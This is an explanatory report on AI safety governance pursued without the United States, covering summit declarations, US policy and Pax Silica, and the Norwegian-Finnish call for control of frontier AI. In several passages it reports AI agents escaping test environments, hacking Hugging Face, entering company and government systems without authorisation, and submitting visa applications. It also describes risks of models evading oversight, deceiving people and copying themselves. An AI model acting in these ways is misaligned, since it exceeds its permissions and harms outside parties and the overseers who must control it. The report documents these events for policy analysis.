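# AI Safety Coalitions Without the United States and the Fragmentation of Global AI Governance

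## What does acting on AI safety without the United States mean?

Governments use the term "AI safety" to mean the effort to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, whether through misuse or through behavior their developers did not intend. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, but people use them everywhere. In 2023 governments, including that of the United States, began holding a series of summits on the problem. Since 2025 the US government has rejected global governance of AI, arguing that regulation could slow innovation. Other states have continued to pass laws and found international bodies, and in September 2026 a group of them called for control of frontier AI. One consequence is fragmentation, the division of AI governance among several bodies and rulebooks that overlap, differ, conflict or leave gaps.

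### Frontier models and who builds them

A general-purpose AI model is one that can do many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. The category comes from the European Union's AI Act of 2024. A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models.

This definition changes as the technology advances. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) describes frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so a model that was at the frontier in 2023 no longer is. Lawmakers often prefer a fixed threshold based on computation. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. *Mapping General-Purpose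 AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) applies that threshold to developers outside the United States and China. Mistral AI in France and Cohere in Canada both train and release general-purpose models, but outside estimates of their computing use put both below the threshold as of July 2026.

Stanford HAI's annual survey, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025 and 30 from China. South Korea followed with five, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. OpenAI produced 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11. These numbers are only a rough guide, because researchers pick the models by hand, for technical advances, historical significance or citations. "Notable" is therefore a wider category than "frontier", and a model whose authors work in two countries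 can count for both. The United States and China are closer in quality than in output. The best American model was 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

Computing power, or compute, the specialised chips that train and run the models, is far more unevenly distributed. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, used customs records to estimate in October 2026 that 72% of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries combined.

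AI compute is distributed somewhat differently by ownership than by location. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned over 70% of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies just over 5%. The Chinese figure leaves out capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad and smuggled chips, which by Epoch AI's median estimate supplied roughly a third of China's compute through 2025. For governments elsewhere, location and ownership are separate sources of influence, since a data centre on their soil falls under their law even when an American company owns it.

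Chip production is even more concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making almost all of the leading chips. Analysts call a stage of the supply chain like this a chokepoint, meaning that it has so few suppliers that they can gain influence by withholding what they make.

### Which risks cross borders

A model acquires its dangerous abilities in training, and every product built on it inherits them. Schwab and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery of children. Whether a model can produce it depends on the developer's choice of training data and safety tuning, but a user may produce it in any country where the model is available. A regulator in that country acts after the developer has already made these important choices.

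At the 2024 Seoul summit, ministers from 27 countries and the EU described two severe risks of this sort in a statement included in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). One is a model that gives non-state groups meaningful help in making or using chemical or biological weapons. The other is a model that evades human oversight by getting around its safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying itself without permission. The Bletchley signatories had also named cyberattacks and disinformation. Each of these could harm people even in a country that had banned the model.

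So far, most evidence on loss of oversight comes from tests. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers published accounts of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during evaluations. Schwab and colleagues report that the institute recorded nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs. AI security institutes, which some countries call AI safety institutes, are government bodies that test advanced models.

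Many harms from AI stay within one country. If an employer's hiring software discriminates, the employer and the applicants are usually in the same country, and its courts can handle the case without help from other countries. The case for international action is much stronger for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, which are the most acute risks from frontier models.

### What makes a commitment bind

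Governments and companies can commit themselves in several ways, and the practical difference lies in what happens when someone breaks the commitment.

All the main summit texts on AI are declarations or similar political statements. No court can enforce them, so a government that ignores one it has signed faces only embarrassment.

Companies can make voluntary pledges. The UK government announced that 16 of them, including firms from the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates, had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that they promised to set thresholds for unacceptable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks sufficiently. A capability threshold is a defined level of model ability at which extra duties or consultations begin. The pledge's weakness is that each company sets its own thresholds,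 and no authority can penalise it for crossing them.

Technical standards are agreed specifications. They can set out, for example, how to test a model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards before its release, which is called pre-deployment testing. A standard is not legally binding by itself, but it gains force when a law refers to it or when large customers refuse to buy products that don't meet it. Schwab and colleagues cite practitioners who expect shared testing methods and standards to turn voluntary commitments into market expectations that work much like regulation.

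Binding rules, meaning legal duties that an authority can enforce, begin with national law. A government can license or tax a company at home, but to reach a developer abroad it has to attach the duty to something the developer wants, usually customers. The duty then becomes a market-access condition, which the developer must meet before selling in that country or group of countries. Binding rules are still scarce. Of the provisions on general-purpose AI that Schwab and colleagues found in twenty jurisdictions outside the United States and China, only 22% were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies, codes and proposals.

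A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and it affects companies only once those states put its terms into their own law. The main example is the Council of Europe's 2024 Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. Eleven states from outside the Council helped to negotiate it. Five were Latin American, and the others were high-income members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. None came from Africa or from South or Southeast Asia. A treaty without the United States could reach American developers only through the laws of its members.

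### Middle powers

The governments that might act without the United States are usually called middle powers. In AI policy, a middle power is a state or bloc, other than the United States and China, with enough market, industrial or diplomatic weight to affect AI rules. Canadian prime minister Mark Carney made the term more common in January 2026 with a speech at Davos urging such states to work together rather than let the great powers coerce them one by one.

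Scholars of international relations have never agreed on which countries count as middle powers. Some go by military and material strength, others by regional influence, conduct in international institutions or how governments describe themselves. Writers on AI use the term more narrowly but still don't agree on a definition. One common usage covers the most advanced economies outside the two leading countries. ECFR's *Capability club*, a commentary from the think tank European Council on Foreign Relations, gives a list of this type: the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea.

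Schwab and colleagues define an AI middle power as a country that hosts no frontier developer but whose market, regional influence or regulation gives it some say over how others deploy a model and what the developer has to demonstrate. Such a country cannot regulate at the point where a company creates a model. They think economic advancement is the wrong test for a middle power because Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of the most demanding duties on AI providers in their sample, and Brazil and Chile are legislating ahead of several members of the G7.

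The choice of definition affects the conclusions people draw. Most governments on the ECFR list put innovation ahead of regulation. The commentary cites Japan's innovation-focused AI law and India's light-touch approach, and recommends that middle powers cooperate first on building AI and later, if at all, on governing it. Including Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile makes the group look more interested in regulation, but reduces its economic weight per member. Under either definition, the label describes a shared position and does not imply a shared policy.

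### Refusing, being left out, or signing something weak

Acting "without the United States" can describe three situations. The United States may refuse to join a text that others accept. Other governments may go ahead without asking it, as a parliament does when it passes its own law, and as the club of middle powers in the ECFR proposal would. Or the United States may sign a text because it requires so little, leaving governments that want more to pursue it without American help. The United States clearly refused to join at the Paris summit, and the New Delhi summit is a plausible case of a text weak enough for it to accept. Other governments did not leave the United States out at any summit in the series.

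| Summit | Main text | First backers | US | China | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris, February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | Yes | No |
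| New Delhi, February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact | 86 countries and two international organisations | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At Bletchley Park, in England, the signatories agreed that frontier models could cause serious and even catastrophic harm, and that their developers had a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They called many AI risks "inherently international". They left each country free to choose its own policies, which helps explain why both the American and Chinese governments could accept the text.

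Seoul produced the most specific language of the series. The ministers planned to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe, and to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. Leaders also backed a network of safety institutes. MLex (2024) reported that China attended the ministers' meeting but was not part of the agreements. The strongest safety text in the series therefore had American but not Chinese support, the reverse of what happened nine months later.

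The Paris host widened the agenda and renamed the event the AI Action Summit. The statement, as published by the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), covers digital divides, jobs, energy use, human rights and market concentration. In a short paragraph on safety, the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and promise to keep addressing AI's risks to the integrity of information and to continue work on transparency. The statement does not mention the thresholds that ministers had planned in Seoul, biological weapons or loss of human control. The number of signatory countries later rose to 61, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*, still without the United States and the United Kingdom. Washington thus turned down a broad statement that demanded little on safety. The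 statement also endorsed coordination in international governance and reaffirmed plans for a UN scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.

A year later in New Delhi, the safety language weakened further. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) does not contain the word "safety". In the closest passage, on "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI, the signatories recognise the importance of security, industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and policy frameworks that enable innovation. They also recognise the Trusted AI Commons, a voluntary collection of shared tools and benchmarks. The passage names no specific danger. The full declaration uses "voluntary" ten times and never uses "governance". India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, nevertheless told reporters that safety and trust were "at the centre", according to Financial Express' *AI summit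 ends with vision for collaborative AI*.

| | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier safety summits | Commends Bletchley and Seoul | No mention |
| Wording on safety | "Safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and a paragraph on trust and safety | "Secure, trustworthy and robust" AI |
| Specific risks | Information integrity | None |
| International governance | Supports coordination, a UN panel and a global dialogue | General cooperation, with respect for national sovereignty |
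| Legal force | None | None |

The American delegation signed this declaration within a day of its leader, Michael Kratsios, telling the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." In an AFP report in Free Malaysia Today, Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said the American signature showed that the declaration suited AI companies and did not meaningfully protect the public. In the same report, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who campaigns for AI safety, said it mattered that there were any commitments at all and that he wanted countries to turn them into binding law.

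Kak is right about the content. Nothing in the declaration requires a developer to change anything, and a government can sign it and reject global governance in the same week without contradicting itself. Her account of the motive is harder to confirm. A 10 February draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) already contained the security paragraph in its final form, so negotiators did not weaken it during the summit to win an American signature. They may have weakened it earlier, since the draft was already a revision, or the Indian hosts may have preferred a text about access and growth.

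Reports of how many signed the New Delhi declaration differ because journalists counted different things on different days. On 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations supported the declaration, Vaishnaw said in Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). AFP counted only the countries and reported 86, while Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted both and reported 88. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had joined by 24 February, bringing the combined total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The foreign ministry's list has since grown to 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development.

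The number of backers is a poor measure of a statement's strength. The New Delhi text has about three times as many backers as the Seoul Ministerial Statement but says far less about dangerous models. The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the Swiss hosts have made the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI" one of its two priorities, as NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) reported.

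## What does the United States reject, and what does it offer instead?

The US government objects to any international body with authority over AI. It still works with other governments on AI. Since 2025 it has set up an export programme, a supply-chain group with 25 signatories and a dialogue with China about AI incidents. At home it has begun to oversee frontier developers, though mostly through voluntary commitments and laws that predate the technology.

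### The position from Paris to Shenzhen

Vice President J.D. Vance presented the new administration's view at the Paris summit in February 2025, where the United States declined to sign the final statement. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) that Vance had tried to turn the conversation from safety to opportunity. Kratsios has given the fullest account of the administration's position since Paris. He presented it to the UN Security Council in September 2025, as NBC News reported in *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*.

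In New Delhi in February 2026, Kratsios said that AI governance must be local because it has to serve the needs of particular people. He complained that too many international forums, including the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, kept up an atmosphere of fear. But he also said the public would trust AI only if policy, including some regulation, protected its interests. He wanted American rules to cover particular uses and sectors rather than AI as a whole.

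Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that international supervision of AI was a "globalist scheme", according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. More than 20 leaders had called for binding safety measures the day before. He likened people who warn about AI to people who warn about climate change. He also announced that the government would now call the technology "super intelligence", which is why recent American documents refer to "SI".

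In the same speech, Trump left room for some oversight. He said the government would monitor the technology and could use its existing law enforcement powers, according to the government technology publication MeriTalk. The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States supported international dialogue on new technologies as long as it did not lead to global governance. He also said the government was already working with frontier developers to test new models.

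Reports differ on what Trump opposed in his latest major statement, to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation", while Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* has "any form of robust regulation". The second wording would extend his objection from international rules to strong national ones. In both versions he also said that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management. This was a change of tone from September, when he called the existential threat from AI a "hoax", as reported in Roytburg's *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (2026). US opposition to global rules has not changed since Paris.

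### The American arguments and the replies to them

American officials most often appeal to self-government. Kratsios told the Security Council that the American people's representatives would regulate on their behalf and that other governments should do the same for their own people. Voters can remove a legislature that regulates badly, but they would have no vote over a global regulator. Kratsios also warned that centralised control in the name of safety makes it more likely that someone will use AI for tyranny. A mistaken global rule would also apply everywhere at once, leaving no country with a different approach for others to learn from.

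Amandeep Gill, the UN's technology envoy, replied in 2025 that this misrepresented the UN's work. NBC News quoted Gill as saying that regulation stays in "sovereign jurisdictions" and that the UN only provides places for governments to cooperate. His description fits the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue. It fits the leaders' call of September 2026 less well, because they asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. Such an institution would not replace national parliaments, but it would be closer to what Kratsios opposes.

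A better reply is that national legislatures cannot deal with these risks alone. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), a diplomatic statement from November that is separate from the 2025 summit text, describes the risks of frontier models as inherently global and states that no state, company or international organisation can manage all of them by itself. Kratsios's own figures support this point. He told the New Delhi summit that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms and that more than three quarters of them live outside the United States. Those foreign users have no vote for Congress, which has the most direct power over the developers, yet they would depend on it for protection if every country regulated only at home.

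Kratsios argues on economic grounds that a preoccupation with safety keeps useful technology from people. He cites nuclear power, whose potential to bring abundance, in his view, went unrealised for decades. He also says that policy focused on speculative risks entrenches the largest companies and shuts developing countries out of the AI economy. The point about large companies has some force, since they can spread the cost of audits and paperwork over far more revenue than a new competitor can.

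American officials have themselves given reasons to think that safety measures can support AI adoption. Kratsios named lack of trust as one of the two main limits on adoption in the United States, and credible testing is one way to earn trust. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told CNBC that the country had promoted aviation and aviation safety at the same time and would do the same with AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If that comparison holds, safety rules need not slow adoption, although badly designed ones still could.

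Some of the companies that would bear the costs also want more oversight. Roytburg reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked AI companies in September to slow the improvement of their models and called for independent evaluators to have complete access to frontier developers. Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly supported the call, and both men were due to brief the Security Council the day after Trump's speech. However, both also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to lock out competitors, according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary. That objection is strongest against duties that fall on every developer and much weaker against rules that cover only the few companies at the frontier.

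The argument about China is the hardest to answer. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the AI race, as The Business Times reported in *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*. The newspaper also reported that China's foreign ministry had called American technology leaders' appeals to pace development "fear-mongering". A government that slowed its own companies would therefore have little reason to expect Beijing to follow.

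UN Secretary-General António Guterres answered with a comparison to the Cold War, when, he said, strategic rivals came to see that they had to manage shared existential risks. The comparison best supports measures that both sides adopt. It does not justify the United States slowing down alone, but the proposals for testing and incident reporting do not require that. A country could also apply them equally to Chinese and American models. Trump said in September that the United States led by at least a year, which would leave time for tests before release. Stanford HAI's March comparison put the best American model 2.7% ahead, which suggests a narrower lead, though a gap in test scores does not translate directly into months.

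### Exports and supply chains

The United States offers other countries access to American technology as an alternative to global rules. In August 2025, two weeks after the White House published its AI Action Plan, Kratsios promoted American AI exports to Asia-Pacific ministers in *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting* (2025). The resulting American AI Exports Program offers the "AI stack", meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that make up a working AI system. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) contrasts this offer with global governance, which it says the United States rejects in favour of "real AI sovereignty".

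In New Delhi Kratsios announced several measures to support the programme:

- A National Champions Initiative would fit partner countries' own technology companies into the American stack.
- An AI Agent Standards Initiative would help industry to write open standards for AI agents.
- Four US agencies that finance trade and development, the Millennium Challenge Corporation among them, and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for imports.
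- A Tech Prosperity Corps, part of the Peace Corps, would send volunteers to help put AI to work in public services.

For a country with little money or technical expertise, these benefits are more tangible than those of a summit declaration. Kratsios promised that customers would own what American companies built for them: "They build it; it's yours." But a government that owns a data centre may still need Washington's permission for some of its uses. In November 2026, Business Standard reported, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that imposes American licensing requirements on data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. The rule is meant to stop China from using American-designed chips in other countries.

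The second part of the offer is Pax Silica, a US-led group that works to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and other inputs to AI. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs it, told the Financial Times that it would help shape an American alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact, according to XYZ's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The compact is a 2024 agreement among UN members on digital cooperation. Helberg argues that its emphasis on "digital sovereignty" encourages countries to waste money duplicating one another's technology.

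The group has produced three main texts, each with its own list of signatories.

| Text | Date | Signatories | What they promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica Declaration | December 2025 | 7 founders, 25 by August 2026 | Stronger supply chains and coordinated economic security |
| Joint Statement on AI Opportunity | June 2026 | 35 | Regulation that favours innovation, joint research and wider access to compute |
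| San Francisco Declaration | November 2026 | 10 | Protection of sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure |

The seven founders of Pax Silica were the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, according to *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from ITIF, an American technology think tank. India joined in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the EU followed in June, according to Business Standard's *India, 34 others sign statement on AI opportunity at Pax Silica Summit* (2026). The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) describes the EU's signature as a commitment to work with partners on AI and supply-chain security.

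Of the three texts, the June statement, which Helberg called the Declaration on AI Opportunity, comes closest to a rival theory of governance. Presenting it, Helberg said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). At the same event, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke of dispelling "the myth" of global AI governance through the UN or the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which China proposed. The 35 signatories, including India, Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, agreed to cooperate on trusted chip supply chains, explore exporting AI stacks together and make cross-border venture capital investment easier, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026). None of the main commitments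 listed in ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) concerns dangerous capabilities.

The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. The declaration defines sensitive technologies as those essential to AI supply chains whose theft, illicit transfer or misuse could threaten the signatories' security or give others undue leverage over them, and it includes ports, energy and communications networks in critical infrastructure. The signatories resolved to set up working groups, and the five proposed so far cover innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience. The declaration is mainly about keeping technology from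 hostile actors and does not discuss testing models or losing control of them. According to a footnote, "super intelligence" means "artificial intelligence" for some participants, so not every signatory has adopted Trump's term.

Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco”* points out that the declaration is not binding and allocates no money. The Italian outlet also reports that the EU had reservations about vague definitions, the word "superintelligence" and the possible effect on its freedom to regulate. Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the Commission were still expected to sign a week later, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Jeffrey Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes complaints that the wider group is unfocused, centred on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. VOA's *US, nine partners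 sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that China's foreign ministry objected to closed, exclusive groupings.

Governments can join Pax Silica without accepting the American view of regulation. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) names the leaders of Australia, Germany, Kazakhstan, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the European Commission among those who signed the September call for control. All six belong to Pax Silica. They evidently want American chips and investment as well as binding safety rules, and the supply-chain texts do not forbid having both. The American promise of regulation that favours innovation is vague enough that a government could claim its safety law meets it. Conflict is more likely if the working group on innovation policy turns that promise into specific demands.

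### Oversight at home

On 29 September 2026, a week after rejecting international supervision at the UN, Trump signed an accord on safety with six company leaders. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Elon Musk for xAI, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Mark Zuckerberg for Meta. The sixth was Jensen Huang, then the head of the chip designer Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers of control:

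1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses it as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

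The companies also promised to meet regularly to agree on standards. The accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is legally voluntary. It has no penalties and does not specify who picks the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) noted. The four layers also don't include a level of risk at which a company must stop, which the companies at the 2024 Seoul summit had promised to define for themselves. AI Central argues that frontier developers already had all four layers in place and that the accord is less demanding than what they had publicly requested. If so, its main effect will be as a template for later legislation.

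On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that could lead to binding rules. Clayton leads it, and it reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Its other members include Ferguson of the FTC and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Associated Press' *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by the start of February 2027. Clayton has ruled out a pause in development and says that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with many harms.

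Incident reporting is one of the task force's priorities. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Clayton wants a process for companies and agencies to identify harms quickly and respond together, and that the task force is considering making reports mandatory. As an example, Clayton cited Anthropic's AI agents, which submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing. The government told the company to help the affected organisations repair their systems. Clayton said that a developer whose product hacks a website is responsible for it, even if the system acted on its own.

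A reporting duty would bring Washington close to one request in the September call for control, which asks governments to set up systems for sharing reports of serious incidents. The two would still differ over who receives the reports, because under Clayton's plan a company would report to American agencies. A foreign government whose systems had been affected would depend on those agencies or the company to warn it.

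US authorities already have some powers that do not depend on a company's consent. AI Central reports that the FTC disclosed an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September and planned to compel testimony from executives. The government has also stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Roytburg, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The administration is intervening, but case by case, so companies and other governments cannot tell in advance which conduct will bring a response.

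Members of Congress disagree about how much further to go. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, described the accord as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments. Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren called it "a recipe for disaster", and Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Trump was not serious about AI's risks. Three House Democrats wrote to the heads of five companies to demand a full list, by 2 October, of their models' attempts to access outside systems, according to Cumhuriyet's *ABD, yapay zeka şirketlerinden yetkisiz sistem ihlallerini talep etti*. They cited an OpenAI agent that had reached confidential data on an Australian government health portal in June.

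States have passed their own AI laws, including California's Senate Bill 53. In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to ban state regulation of AI for ten years, but the Senate rejected the ban, Common Dreams reported. OpenAI has since dropped its opposition to California safety bills, according to AI Central. Kratsios says the administration wants a national framework, which Congress could use to override state laws. Until it does, state lawmakers have power over frontier developers and need not follow the White House's position, so foreign governments may find partners in California that they lack in the federal government.

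### Talks with China

The United States has been most willing to discuss AI risks with China, its main competitor. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Bessent said that the two countries would draw up a protocol on best practices to keep advanced models away from non-state groups. He told CNBC that the talks were possible only because the United States was ahead (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*).

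In September, American negotiators proposed that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. Export controls on chips were not on the agenda. Trump and Chinese president Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November, as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But Trump immediately said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and did not want to open up its technology to a country it was beating.

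By mid-November the channel was still not working. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that the two governments had relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Bessent said that negotiators would use the Asia-Pacific meeting in Shenzhen to work out how to warn each other of safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. This brief item from a news aggregator is weak evidence of an agreement, and the phrase could cover anything from an emergency phone line to common safety tests. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit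 in Miami in December.

These talks are consistent with rejecting a global regulator, since two governments can exchange warnings without giving up authority. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that AI governance must be local. The United States is negotiating with China because an incident in one country could become a security crisis for the other, and smaller countries face the same danger with less ability to respond. Because the planned channel includes only the United States and China, Australia, whose health portal the OpenAI agent entered, would not receive a warning through it.

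## Which governments have called for control of frontier AI, and what do they ask?

On 21 September 2026, the leaders of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission called for tighter control of frontier AI, including shared reports of serious incidents. Norway and Finland organised the statement, which neither the United States nor China signed. Britain, France and Canada have promoted their own plans, which involve some of the same countries. All of these plans are voluntary so far, but they differ in whom they address and how much they depend on American consent.

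### What the Norwegian-Finnish call asks for

Jonas Gahr Støre, the prime minister of Norway, and Alexander Stubb, the president of Finland, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) at the UN in New York. Støre told the Norwegian newspaper VG that he was responding to concerns from people in the AI companies, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The one-page call, published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland, cites AI systems that had recently got around test safeguards and entered real-world systems without permission. It states that AI must stay under human control and comply with international law, and makes requests of companies, governments and UN members.

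The leaders ask companies to develop transparent safety protocols that include mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation, with qualified evaluators getting "sufficient access to assess risks". Only a government can make such testing mandatory, however, and the leaders do not promise to pass laws. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the measures as binding, which is a fair reading of the aim but goes further than the wording.

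The leaders also do not define a frontier model, so it is unclear whether their request covers Cohere, which is based in one of the signatory countries. They don't explain who counts as a qualified evaluator or how much access is enough. CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* describes one possible answer on access, Amodei's proposal to give evaluators access like that of an employee. Most importantly, the leaders don't say what should happen after a model fails a test. The developer could delay the release, add safeguards or simply publish the finding, and all three would be compatible with the text.

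Testing before release also carries its own risks, as the July incidents showed. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked the AI software platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude entered three companies' systems during testing. A duty to test would not have prevented either incident. The tests themselves have to be secure, which the leaders do not mention.

The signatories want governments and regional organisations to adopt common standards, be more transparent and share reports of serious safety incidents. They again leave the details to others, including how harmful an incident must be to be reported, how quickly someone must report it, and whether the report goes to every government or only to those affected. Confidentiality is a difficulty because a report detailed enough to help defenders may also show attackers how to repeat the incident.

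In the same request, the leaders call on governments to make sure that all regions, including countries with little technical capacity, have access to scientific expertise and "trusted evaluation". Without such access, a government that has no AI security institute must rely on what developers and richer countries tell it. The leaders do not say who would pay for this. Singapore, one of the signatories, could share the evaluation tools that its AI Safety Institute develops. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, responded to the call by saying that practical work had to back up international cooperation, according to CNA.

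The request to UN members is the most ambitious and the most cautiously worded. UN members are asked to build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. Støre compared this institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons. According to Infocom, Stubb told POLITICO that he would personally prefer a similar body within the UN. But he left its form open so that governments with reservations about the UN would not reject the idea outright.

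The ability to convene states would depend on the other requests, because governments can meet when a model crosses a threshold only if someone has defined the threshold, tested the model and reported the result. As Hindustan Times points out, the call does not set up an agency, name any thresholds or create a global testing regime, so governments would still have to negotiate all of these. "Verification" could mean checking a developer's paperwork or sending inspectors into a data centre, and governments that would accept the first may refuse the second.

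Singapore is one of the signatories. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told the General Assembly on 27 September that UN members should consider a framework convention on AI safeguards, following the UN's approach to climate change. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that he also spoke of an institution for common technical standards. A framework convention is a treaty in which states first agree on general aims and a way of meeting regularly, and add detailed duties later. More countries can join at the start because they promise little, but the duties may take years to follow.

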